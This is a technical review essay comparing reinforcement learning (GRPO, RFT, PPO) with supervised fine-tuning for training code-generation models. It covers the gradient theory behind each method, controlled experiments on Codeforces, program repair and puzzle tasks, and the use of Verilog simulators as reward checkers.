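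Kumar and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the method doesn't depend on a capable debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, the trained model scored 78.9% on HumanEval, above the debugger's 70.7%. They take this as evidence that the policy wasn't just absorbing the debugger's knowledge. But the starting model already scored 78.6%, and plain GRPO reached 79.0% without a debugger. On MBPP, the policy trained with the small debugger scored 66.1%, below GRPO's 67.4%. The policy beat GRPO on both benchmarks only with stronger debuggers. One was the 7-billion-parameter model used for the results in the table, which was better at programming than the policy. The other was Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which brought the policy to 83.7% on HumanEval and 67.8% on MBPP. EGCA therefore seems to need both a correct solution to each problem and a fairly strong second model, and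 anyone who has those could also use them to produce training examples for SFT.

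## What theory says about imitation and reward

GRPO's first update from a fresh batch is close to SFT on the model's own programs. For a pass/fail reward, a short calculation gives the exact relationship and narrows down where any advantage of RL could come from.

### One gradient, three weightings

Take a single problem. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes program $y$, and let $C$ be the set of programs that pass the tests. The pass rate $p$ is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over $C$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, so $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and

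$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi(y) = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = p \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The fraction $\pi(y)/p$ is the share of program $y$ among the passing programs, so the last sum is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over passing programs. If $g$ denotes this average, then $\nabla p = p\,g$. SFT follows $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ when $y$ is the example answer, so $g$ is an SFT update on programs that the model wrote and that passed the tests.

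The training methods differ in how they scale it:

- RFT averages over the passing programs for each problem, which gives $g$ itself. Since $g = \nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$, RFT's first step climbs $\log p$.
- GRPO without the standard deviation weights each program by its reward minus the group mean. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over everything the policy writes. What remains is $p\,g$, so this version climbs $p$.
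- Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived these results and showed that many other RL methods for language models also climb some increasing function of $p$. The identities hold for large groups, and for GRPO they leave out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length. The table shows how much each method multiplies $\nabla p$:

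| Method | Climbs | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the standard deviation | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| RFT, equal weight per problem | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

RFT, the method closest to SFT, emphasizes hard problems the most, but only if the trainer weights every problem equally. If the trainer pools all the passing programs, a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 supplies 19 times as many examples as one with a pass rate of 0.05. This cancels the factor of $1/p$, so RFT maximizes the pass rate $p$, as GRPO does without division by the standard deviation. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that every rule for sampling training problems also amounts to a choice of objective.

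The 20 in the table is also out of reach with few samples, because two thirds of groups of eight contain no passing program when $p$ is 0.05. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the average multiplier for $N$ samples as $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which is 6.7 for eight samples and 11.2 for sixteen. The same paper connects the weights to pass@k:

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

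With $N$ samples the sum stops at pass@N. Climbing $p$ keeps only the first term.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing GRPO's advantages by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which brings the objective close to $\log p$. On mathematics problems, two Qwen3 models trained this way matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. When a perfect checker picked out the right answers, they also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach GRPO's results. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. For a single problem, all the functions have the same maximum, and a flexible enough model could reach it on every problem at once. Both positions can hold, because real training stops long before that point, and the weights affect which problems the model has learned by then.

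### How ordinary SFT differs

Suppose a policy has only three answers to the problem of adding up odd numbers at even positions. It writes the correct loop with probability 0.3, the correct one-liner with probability 0.1, and the loop that starts from the wrong position with probability 0.6. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities come from a softmax of the scores, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. One update changes the scores in these proportions:

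| Update | Correct loop | One-liner | Wrong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with the loop as reference | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| SFT with the one-liner as reference | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| RFT | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.60 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Standard GRPO | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.49 |

The RFT and GRPO rows all show changes in the same direction and differ only in size. SFT on one reference answer lowers the score of the other correct program, because raising one answer's probability leaves less for the rest. But SFT can also teach a program that the policy would almost never write. If the one-liner had a probability of one in a billion, SFT could still make it more likely, while RFT and GRPO would almost certainly never sample it.

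Rewarding programs that pass their tests favors the correct answers the model already writes most often. If a model is three times as likely to write a correct loop as a correct one-liner, the reward reinforces the loop three times as much, so the loop's lead grows.

RFT and GRPO start to differ once the model has changed, because RFT keeps training on programs from the old model. If it could fit them perfectly, the policy would write the loop 75% of the time and the one-liner 25% of the time, and never fail. But RFT has no programs to train on for problems where no sample passed. With a pass rate of 0.01, eight samples have an 8% chance of including a pass. If training on related problems raises the pass rate to 0.1, eight fresh samples have a 57% chance, but RFT doesn't draw new samples. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that sampling from the current model has an advantage late in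 training.

GRPO also makes failing programs less likely, but on average this pushes the model in the same direction as making passing programs more likely, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over all programs. In large groups, failures contribute a fraction of GRPO's average update equal to the pass rate $p$, which is 5% at $p = 0.05$ and 95% at $p = 0.95$. Learning from failures can still make the update less noisy, especially on problems that the model nearly always solves.

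### Where the extra information comes from

Sampling from a model can't create new information about programming, so anything RL learns beyond the demonstrations has to come from the reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this for preference tuning. There, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then run RL against it. The paper proves that RL and direct training on the same choices reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, RL usually does better. The researchers found most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so a good reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a good policy.

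Tests strengthen the case for using RL on code because developers supply them, and they can contain information that the demonstrations lack. The amount of information is small, though. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that $k$ pass/fail results carry at most $k$ bits. At a pass rate of 0.05, eight rollouts carry about 2.3 bits. A demonstration contains far more information, but much of it concerns variable names and layout, and the demonstration doesn't mark which details make the program work.

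### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) became a slogan for this idea. They tested it on two tasks outside coding. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

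Starting from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some SFT, Chu and colleagues continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. These are the scores under the changed rules, as success rates for the card game and the accuracy of single steps for navigation:

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
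| Cards, shown as a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lost more than RL gained on every task, and far more in navigation than in the card game. The RL gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. In the text version of the card game, RL gained about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking but only about half a point with one.

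RL also needed SFT, because without any SFT the Llama model's output rambled, the checker had nothing to score, and every RL run failed. RL could not fix a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

An accuracy of 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a handful of directions, which suggests that the SFT model could still navigate but kept answering in compass terms. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one, so a model that ignored the new rule would do well, while one that had forgotten how to play would fail.

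These are the percentage success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the card game. "Varied rules" means the value of the face cards changed between training examples.

| Training | Face cards 10, as in training | All 5 | 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
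| SFT on reasoning and answers | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT on reasoning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 0 |

The 68% in the first row is strong evidence that the model could still play but was ignoring the stated rule. The rule had never changed during training, so the model could fit the SFT data without using it. Varying the rules during training fixed this when the face cards all counted as 5.

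Varied rules alone brought the score to only 6% on Chu and colleagues' own test, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. That test also includes numbers that never appeared in training, and the model needed examples with written reasoning to handle them. Fixed prompts therefore explain only part of the original result.

The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same task, and they kept only its correct answers. SFT on these examples matched or beat RL on almost every test, which shows that the SFT objective can produce a model that generalises. Because the examples came from an earlier RL run, it remains open whether a developer could get such examples without RL.

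### Theorems about coverage

Another explanation is that SFT data contain too few ways of solving each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, prove a version of this for a very simple transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They assume the following:

- Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods of solution. The prompt contains a type of cue for each method, mixed with filler.
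- The model has one attention layer, which controls how much weight each part of the prompt gets. Training changes only this layer. A fixed output layer already links every cue to its answer.
- Training consists of one gradient step, starting from attention weights of zero.
- In the SFT data, one common method keeps a substantial share of the examples as $K$ grows, while the share of every other method shrinks towards zero.
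- RL follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, without sampling any answers.

On prompts like those in training, RL and SFT then each have at most a $\log K / K$ chance of giving a wrong answer. They can differ on new prompts that contain only one type of cue, so that only one of the $K$ answers is right. RL's error is at most of order $1/K^3$ whichever cue appears. SFT does as well on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its examples, but on methods that make up $1/K$ or less, it gives the right answer at most half the time.

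The theorem only weakly supports Hou and colleagues' view that a larger SFT dataset can match RL, though they take it as support. With 1,000 methods, $1/\log K$ is about 14%, and at most six methods can each have a 14% share. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem concerns large $K$ and ignores constant factors. A larger dataset makes rare methods more likely to appear, but it doesn't raise their share once they do.

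The guarantee for RL relies on an even more convenient assumption, that the attention weights start at zero. The model therefore starts out treating all the cues alike, and the exact gradient keeps it that way. A real policy starts with strong preferences, and GRPO most strongly reinforces correct programs that are already common. It does not reinforce a method that never appears in a rollout. Because the theorem uses the exact gradient, it omits sampling, the main obstacle to RL on hard problems.

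Hou and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. The average score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after RL. SFT gave these averages:

| Who wrote the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL sampled, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
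| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% the RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

More data closed the gap only when most of it came from the RL-trained model, so these results have the same circularity as Lin and colleagues'. The averages may also reflect answer formats more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem and 45.7% after RL. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model was probably not answering in the format the scoring software required. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 6.3 points of the 8.9-point difference in average score between RL and this version of SFT.

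### Predictions for experiments

RL should have its largest advantage over SFT when the model already solves a problem some of the time and the demonstrations show only a few of the many programs that would work. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In its analysis, SFT learns most slowly when successful solutions vary most, which happens under the same conditions where RL needs the fewest samples. One result on formally verified code, from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), fits this prediction. SFT on reference proofs made the model worse, while RL with a pass/fail reward did better than SFT.

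RL's advantage should shrink when the SFT examples vary the instructions, include reasoning, or come from a model that has already been through RL. It should shrink further when RL is compared with RFT on fresh samples, with problems weighted in the same way, because the average updates are then nearly identical. A large gap between GRPO and that kind of RFT would be evidence against this explanation.

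RL should add nothing when every rollout fails, and almost nothing when nearly every rollout passes. It should also add little after SFT on plentiful, correct demonstrations that closely match the test problems. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which one pass of SFT over the demonstrations raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO from the same starting point reached 0.314. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so the pilot provides little evidence of how much RL could have improved the model, but there was much less room for improvement after SFT.

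The derivation concerns programs that pass the tests, whether or not they are correct. If the tests accept a wrong program that the model often writes, RL should make that program more common, but SFT on correct demonstrations should not.

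## Head-to-head experiments on the same problems

If the theory is right, RL's lead over SFT should depend on who wrote the SFT answers. A direct test is to train copies of one model with each method on the same problems, changing as little else as possible. Making the comparison fair is hard. RL requires generating and running programs at every step, so each step takes far more compute than a step of SFT, while SFT can reuse the same answers hundreds of times. Researchers have to choose what to hold equal: the score on the training problems, the number of sampled answers, or only the problems themselves.

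### Sixty-four problems, five distances

The most detailed comparison comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, who asked how far learning from one problem carries over to others. They took 64 problems from Codeforces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, found hard but could solve at least once in eight attempts. They trained the model on these problems alone and then tested it at five distances from them:

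- **Recall:** the training problems themselves, answered in Python as in training.
- **C++:** the same problems, answered in C++.
- **New story:** the same task and the same tests, with a completely different description. For example, a maze whose cells turn to lava and back became a pair of railway lines whose segments close and reopen.
- **Same category:** a different problem from the same family of algorithms, such as graph problems.
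- **Unrelated:** a recent Codeforces problem with no deliberate link to the training problem.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then solved each one without seeing the original, and its solution had to pass the original tests.

The SFT runs used a reference answer for each problem, with written reasoning followed by Python code. The GRPO runs used eight rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 for passing every test. Longer training tends to raise the scores on both the training problems and the new ones, so a comparison of finished models would mix up how much each had learned with how well it carried over. Zhang and colleagues instead compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, that had about the same recall. These are the pass@1 scores at a recall of about 0.6:

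| Training | Recall | C++ | New story | Same category | Unrelated | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0 |
| SFT on reference answers | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 900 |
| RFT | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 250 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 170 |

GRPO scores highest at every distance from the training problems. SFT on reference answers helped with C++, but it barely helped when the story changed, and it did worse than no training on other problems in the same category. Each column covers only 64 problems, so GRPO's lead of 0.13 over this SFT run on C++ is about eight problems, and its lead of 0.04 over RFT on unrelated problems is fewer than three.

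There is one exception to GRPO's lead over reference SFT. At a recall of 0.4, SFT scores 0.41 on C++ and GRPO only 0.34, although GRPO is still ahead at the other distances. The C++ scores at later checkpoints suggest why:

| Recall | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ score after SFT | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | not reached |
| C++ score after GRPO | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

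With SFT, the model made nearly all its progress on C++ in the first 100 steps. Over the next 1,800 steps, it got much better at the training problems in Python, but its C++ score hardly moved. With GRPO, the two scores rose together. Apparently the model learned something about the problems early in SFT, and after that mostly learned the particular Python answers.

GRPO at a recall of 0.6 scores higher than reference SFT did at any of the matched checkpoints, so its lead doesn't depend on comparing the two at equal recall. The best reference SFT scores at those checkpoints were 0.44 on C++, 0.32 on new stories, 0.21 on the same category and 0.26 on unrelated problems.

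The amount of repetition is a bigger concern. With 64 problems and 64 examples per step, each SFT step was about one pass through the data, so by step 900 the model had trained on each reference answer about 900 times. SFT runs normally make only a few passes. The poor results on other problems may therefore have more to do with training repeatedly on a tiny dataset than with SFT in general.

A larger run with 256 training problems fits this explanation. GRPO still led on C++, and by less on new stories, but the methods converged on same-category and unrelated problems. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 64-problem experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At a recall of about 0.5, GRPO beat SFT by 0.13 to 0.06 on C++ and by 0.25 to 0.20 on new stories. They describe the scores on same-category and unrelated problems as converging here too, but GRPO's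 lead on same-category problems, 0.18 to 0.11, was larger than its lead on new stories. The evidence for GRPO's advantage is therefore stronger on closely related problems than on distant ones.

### Why the reference answers carried over poorly

SFT on Python answers damaged the model's C++, which was part of the problem. Averaged over training, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main reason for the gap on C++. But RFT, which also trained only on Python programs, had a failure rate of 6.8%, close to GRPO's, and still scored 0.40 on C++, compared with 0.41 for reference SFT. If compile errors were the main problem, RFT should have scored much better than reference SFT. Most of RFT's C++ programs compiled, but too many were wrong or too slow.

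The new stories exposed a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the failed programs and classify the first thing that went wrong in each. These are the numbers of failures from choosing the wrong algorithm:

| Training | Original problems | Same problems with a new story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 177 |
| SFT on reference answers | 62 | 172 |
| GRPO | 44 | 125 |

SFT taught the model which algorithm to use for the original descriptions, but most of what it learned didn't carry over to the retold problems. What it learned from GRPO carried over only partly. The untrained model solved 63% of the retold problems when its prompt included the original problem and a worked solution, compared with 38% after GRPO at a recall of 0.6. So the model could solve many more of these problems than it did after either kind of training, but it often failed to recognise them.

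SFT on another model's answers generalized even less well than SFT on the reference answers. After training on solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the scores at a recall of 0.6 were 0.28 on C++, 0.17 on the same category and 0.14 on unrelated problems. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model) of each set of SFT answers. It was 1.30 for the model's own answers, 2.51 for the reference answers and 4.29 for the GPT-OSS answers. Training helped less elsewhere when the answers had higher perplexity. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on three sets of answers that may also have differed in length, quality and style of reasoning.

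Hints in the training prompts can also narrow what RL teaches. Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of GRPO, one that added pseudocode to the prompts and one that added a short statement of the key idea. The model reached a recall of 0.6 in 70 steps with pseudocode and 60 with the key idea, compared with 170 for ordinary GRPO. Its scores on C++ and new stories stayed close to those of ordinary GRPO. On problems in the same category, however, it scored 0.23 with pseudocode and 0.22 with the key idea, compared with 0.33 for ordinary GRPO. On unrelated problems, it scored 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.35. The hints made successful rollouts easier to find, but the model may have learned to solve the training problems without practising how to find the key idea.

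### RL against SFT on the model's own answers

In RFT, the model writes the SFT answers itself, so differences in style can't explain any advantage RL has over it. RFT is also the form of SFT closest to RL, since the first updates of the two methods differ mainly in how they weight the problems. If RL's advantage came entirely from the source of the answers, RL and RFT should perform about equally well.

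In an early test, *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained on CodeContests. The models had up to three attempts at each problem and saw the results of the public tests after each failure. For RL, the researchers used PPO and rewarded a final program that passed all the tests, including hidden ones. For SFT, they had the 70-billion-parameter model work through each training problem 100 times, then fine-tuned on the 313,639 conversations that ended in success. Because the 70-billion-parameter model generated these conversations itself, its results compare RL with RFT.

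*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on program repair, using GRPO instead of PPO. It gave Qwen3.5 models 5,274 programs, each with one faulty line. The SFT baseline was rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

The most carefully matched comparison, in Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), uses arithmetic puzzles rather than coding problems. The model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then give a result such as the count or the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RFT and with GRPO, using the same 100 problems, the same checker and 19,200 sampled answers for each method. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a weak RFT result.

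The table gives percentages of test problems solved. For the contest problems, the model could use up to three attempts.

| Task and model | Before | SFT on own correct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5 | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| Program repair, Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5 | 41.2 | 55.1 |
| Program repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2 | 47.9 | 63.9 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Base | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

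RL leads by between 9 and 16 points in every row. The source of the answers therefore can't explain all of its advantage.

Compute might explain some of the gap between RL and SFT, at least on the contest problems, because Gehring and colleagues didn't use equal compute for the two methods. Their settings imply about 1.3 million sampled conversations for the SFT data and about 2 million for the RL run on the larger model, so RL didn't see vastly more attempts. But the RL run used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours, far more compute than a few passes of SFT would need.

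Training with several attempts per problem also helped. RL with only one attempt per problem brought the larger model to 32.9% when it was tested with three attempts, above SFT's 27.2% but well below the 40.1% from RL with feedback. The SFT data probably contained few good examples of repair, because the Llama models often resubmitted the same program after seeing it fail before they were trained. For the 8-billion-parameter model, RL with feedback raised the score from 10.5% to 16.0%, while SFT on the larger model's conversations, a form of distillation, left it at 10.0%. When the smaller model had three independent attempts without feedback, RL lowered its score from 11.8% to 9.7%, so RL had taught it to use the test results rather than to write better first drafts.

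The number puzzle results suggest that RFT lags behind because it trains on few solutions to hard problems. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training problems but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT trained on, because the model rarely solved them. GRPO gives rare successes more weight. On the 100 hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, RFT scored between 23.3% and 29.7% depending on the training set, and GRPO scored 58.0% with the same mixed training set as in the table. On easy problems, the methods scored about the same.

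Chaudhry also measured how much fresh samples help by running RFT in three rounds, with the model writing new answers after each round, on 73 training problems that the starting model solved only some of the time. Ordinary RFT scored 66.9% with these problems, three-round RFT 70.1% and GRPO 77.8%, so fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap between ordinary RFT and GRPO.

In theory, RFT on fresh samples should come close to RL if it weights the problems in the same way. But three-round RFT refreshed its samples only three times, while GRPO did so 300 times. Three-round RFT also pooled all the correct answers, so it still gave most weight to the easier problems. A fair test of the theory would have to remove both differences, so the remaining 7.7-point gap is not good evidence against it.

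In program repair, RL also led to more needless edits, which the pass rate doesn't measure. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model edited 13.8 lines on average to fix a one-line fault, compared with 10.2 after SFT. Zhan and colleagues also asked their models to fix programs that were already correct. The model left 30.6% of these programs untouched before training, 34.9% after SFT and 19.3% after GRPO, though the GRPO model didn't break more of them than the SFT model did. The reward didn't discourage needless changes, and the SFT examples happened to contain fewer of them. A developer who has to review every changed line might reasonably prefer the SFT model despite its lower pass rate.

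### A result in the other direction

In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) found that SFT outperformed reinforcement learning. In their benchmark, AlgoREval, models must write well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, in seven programming languages. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 447 examples covering 56 algorithms. The SFT run used the model's own correct programs, which existed for 367 of the examples, so this too was RFT. Both runs made three passes through their data and trained the same small set of added weights.

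Maveli and colleagues tested the model on 152 problems with other algorithms. It solved 137 (90.1%) before training, 143 (94.1%) after SFT and 140 (92.1%) after GRPO.

A different choice of test algorithms could easily reverse this order. When Maveli and colleagues repeated the SFT run on three other random splits of the algorithms, the average gain was only 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Both the original gain of 3.9 and a loss are well within that spread. The team didn't repeat the GRPO run, so we can't tell whether SFT would have stayed ahead.

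The results for individual languages are even less certain. GRPO's largest gain, 14.3 points on JavaScript, is a difference of three problems out of 21, and its 9.5-point loss on C++ is a difference of two problems.

The setup also put GRPO at a disadvantage. The model already solved nine in ten of the test problems, so it had little room to improve with either method. Maveli and colleagues also describe putting all the examples for one algorithm into a single GRPO group, across languages and input formats. Suppose the model always gets the Python version right and usually gets the Rust version wrong. In ordinary GRPO, the Python programs would have their own group, and every advantage would be zero because their rewards would be identical. In a mixed group, the Python programs get positive advantages and most of the Rust programs get negative ones, because Rust is harder for the model. These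 effects cancel out over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

The tests are also weak. Each problem has one fixed input, and for languages other than Python the prompt gives the expected output, so a program that just printed that output would pass. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that a single input misses edge cases such as empty or disconnected graphs. These weaknesses affect both the SFT data and the GRPO reward, which rely on the same check.

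### When the demonstrations are nearly perfect

SFT is a much stronger option when correct answers are available for problems just like those in the test. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* studied this situation, although its task isn't code generation. The model reads the settings and logs of a failing AI training job, then returns a structured answer containing the faults, computed quantities such as the true batch size, and corrected settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit.

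The 1,200 demonstrations came from the program that generated the tasks, so they were always right. The pilot described earlier used one pass of SFT over them. The full experiment used two passes, and 60 steps of GRPO instead of 15. These are the average rewards:

| Training | Hard test set | Unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
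| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

SFT accounts for almost the whole improvement. In the main analysis, which excluded some simpler task types, GRPO added an estimated 0.22 points out of 100 beyond SFT on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the unfamiliar tasks, it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice.

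The paper's explanation is that the SFT model kept making the same mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't fully solved, all three test samples got the same score. GRPO can't learn from a group of rollouts that all get the same partial score. SFT may have removed the errors that varied from sample to sample, which GRPO can learn from, and left the consistent ones.

This may well be part of the explanation, but agreement among three samples doesn't show that the training groups of eight were uniform. Suppose 80% of the answers to a task get the same score and the rest get various other scores. Three samples would then agree about half the time, but eight would agree only about one time in six. The training groups also used a higher sampling temperature, which should have made them more varied.

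The short RL stage is another possible reason. With 16 tasks per step, 60 steps cover 960 tasks, which is less than one pass through the training set, whereas SFT made two. The experiment also used only one 3-billion-parameter model and one training run. The paper limits its claim to this scale and notes that perfect demonstrations favour SFT.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, SFT on correct reference proofs made the model worse, probably because the examples didn't match the task. Each example gave a finished proof as a single answer, but the model had to repair a failing attempt step by step, and a finished proof doesn't show which change to try next. RL trained the model on these repairs. The model reached 93.5% on the code-generation task when the reward gave credit for each verified part of the proof, compared with 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward.

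### How much depends on who wrote the answers

The RFT run by Zhang and colleagues is the best-controlled test of this question because it kept the problems and training settings of their ordinary SFT run and changed only the answers. At a recall of 0.6, switching from reference answers to the model's own closed about 70% of the gap between SFT and GRPO on same-category and unrelated problems, about 40% on new stories, and none on C++. The remaining gap on unrelated problems is doubtful, since RFT led GRPO there by about five points at recalls of 0.4 and 0.5.

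In this experiment, RL seemed to generalise better to distant problems mostly because it didn't imitate someone else's answers. RL's advantage on problems closer to the training problems needs another explanation, as does its lead over RFT on contest problems, program repair and number puzzles. Fresh samples and more weight on hard problems probably both contribute, but only the effect of fresh samples was measured directly here, on a task without code.

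A model's own answers are safe to imitate, but only answers from outside can teach it something it never does, and they sometimes help far more than RL. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), for example, 30 steps of RL without SFT raised a model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 21.7% to 24.9%. The same amount of RL after SFT on stronger models' answers brought it to between 43.0% and 48.7%. A developer who has plentiful, correct answers that match the intended use should therefore start with SFT. If the developer has only a few dozen reference solutions in a style unfamiliar to the model, RFT is the safer form of SFT, and RL is likely to do even better if the model already solves some of the problems.

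## Circuit design and other languages with few examples

CodeNet, a public dataset of programs, contains 3.2 million samples in Python but only 10,800 in Julia, a language for scientific computing (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, *Selective Left-Shift*, 2026). Examples are also scarce in Verilog, a circuit design language, because chip companies keep most of their designs secret. Developers who want a model for such a language usually generate examples with a stronger model or with the model itself, run SFT on them, and then run RL, using a simulator or compiler to check the model's code. Most of the evidence about RL for these languages comes from scoring the model after each stage.

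### Scores between the stages

Suppose a model solves 30% of the test problems at first, 57% after SFT, and then 73% after RL. The last 16 points are the gain from adding RL to that particular SFT model. Someone who already has such a model needs this number to decide whether to add RL.

But it can't show whether more or better SFT would have helped as much for the same computing time, and none of the projects described here made that comparison. The four Verilog projects also leave out a simpler control, RL on the starting model with no SFT.

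Comparing the gain from SFT with the gain from RL doesn't show which method is better, because SFT goes first and makes the easy improvements, such as declaring variables properly and putting the code where the scoring software looks for it. RL might have made some of these improvements if it had gone first.

### A simulator as the judge

A Verilog module describes a circuit with input and output connections called ports. In a combinational circuit, such as an adder, the outputs depend only on the current inputs. A sequential circuit also has memory. It usually updates in step with a clock signal, and a reset signal returns it to a known state. This counter, for example, goes from 0 to 9 and starts again:

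```verilog
module counter(input clk, input reset, output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset || q == 9) q <= 0;
    else q <= q + 1;
endmodule
```

`posedge clk` means the update happens whenever the clock signal rises. A single input and expected output, as in an MBPP test, can't check such a circuit, because its output depends on all the inputs since the last reset.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, instead compare each candidate with a reference design from GitHub by running both in a simulator. Their checker works as follows:

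1. Yosys, an open-source tool for processing Verilog, reads the reference and extracts the ports and their widths. For a sequential circuit, the checker also finds the clock and reset signals. It works out whether the circuit updates when the clock rises or falls, whether a reset waits for the clock, and whether a 1 or a 0 triggers it.
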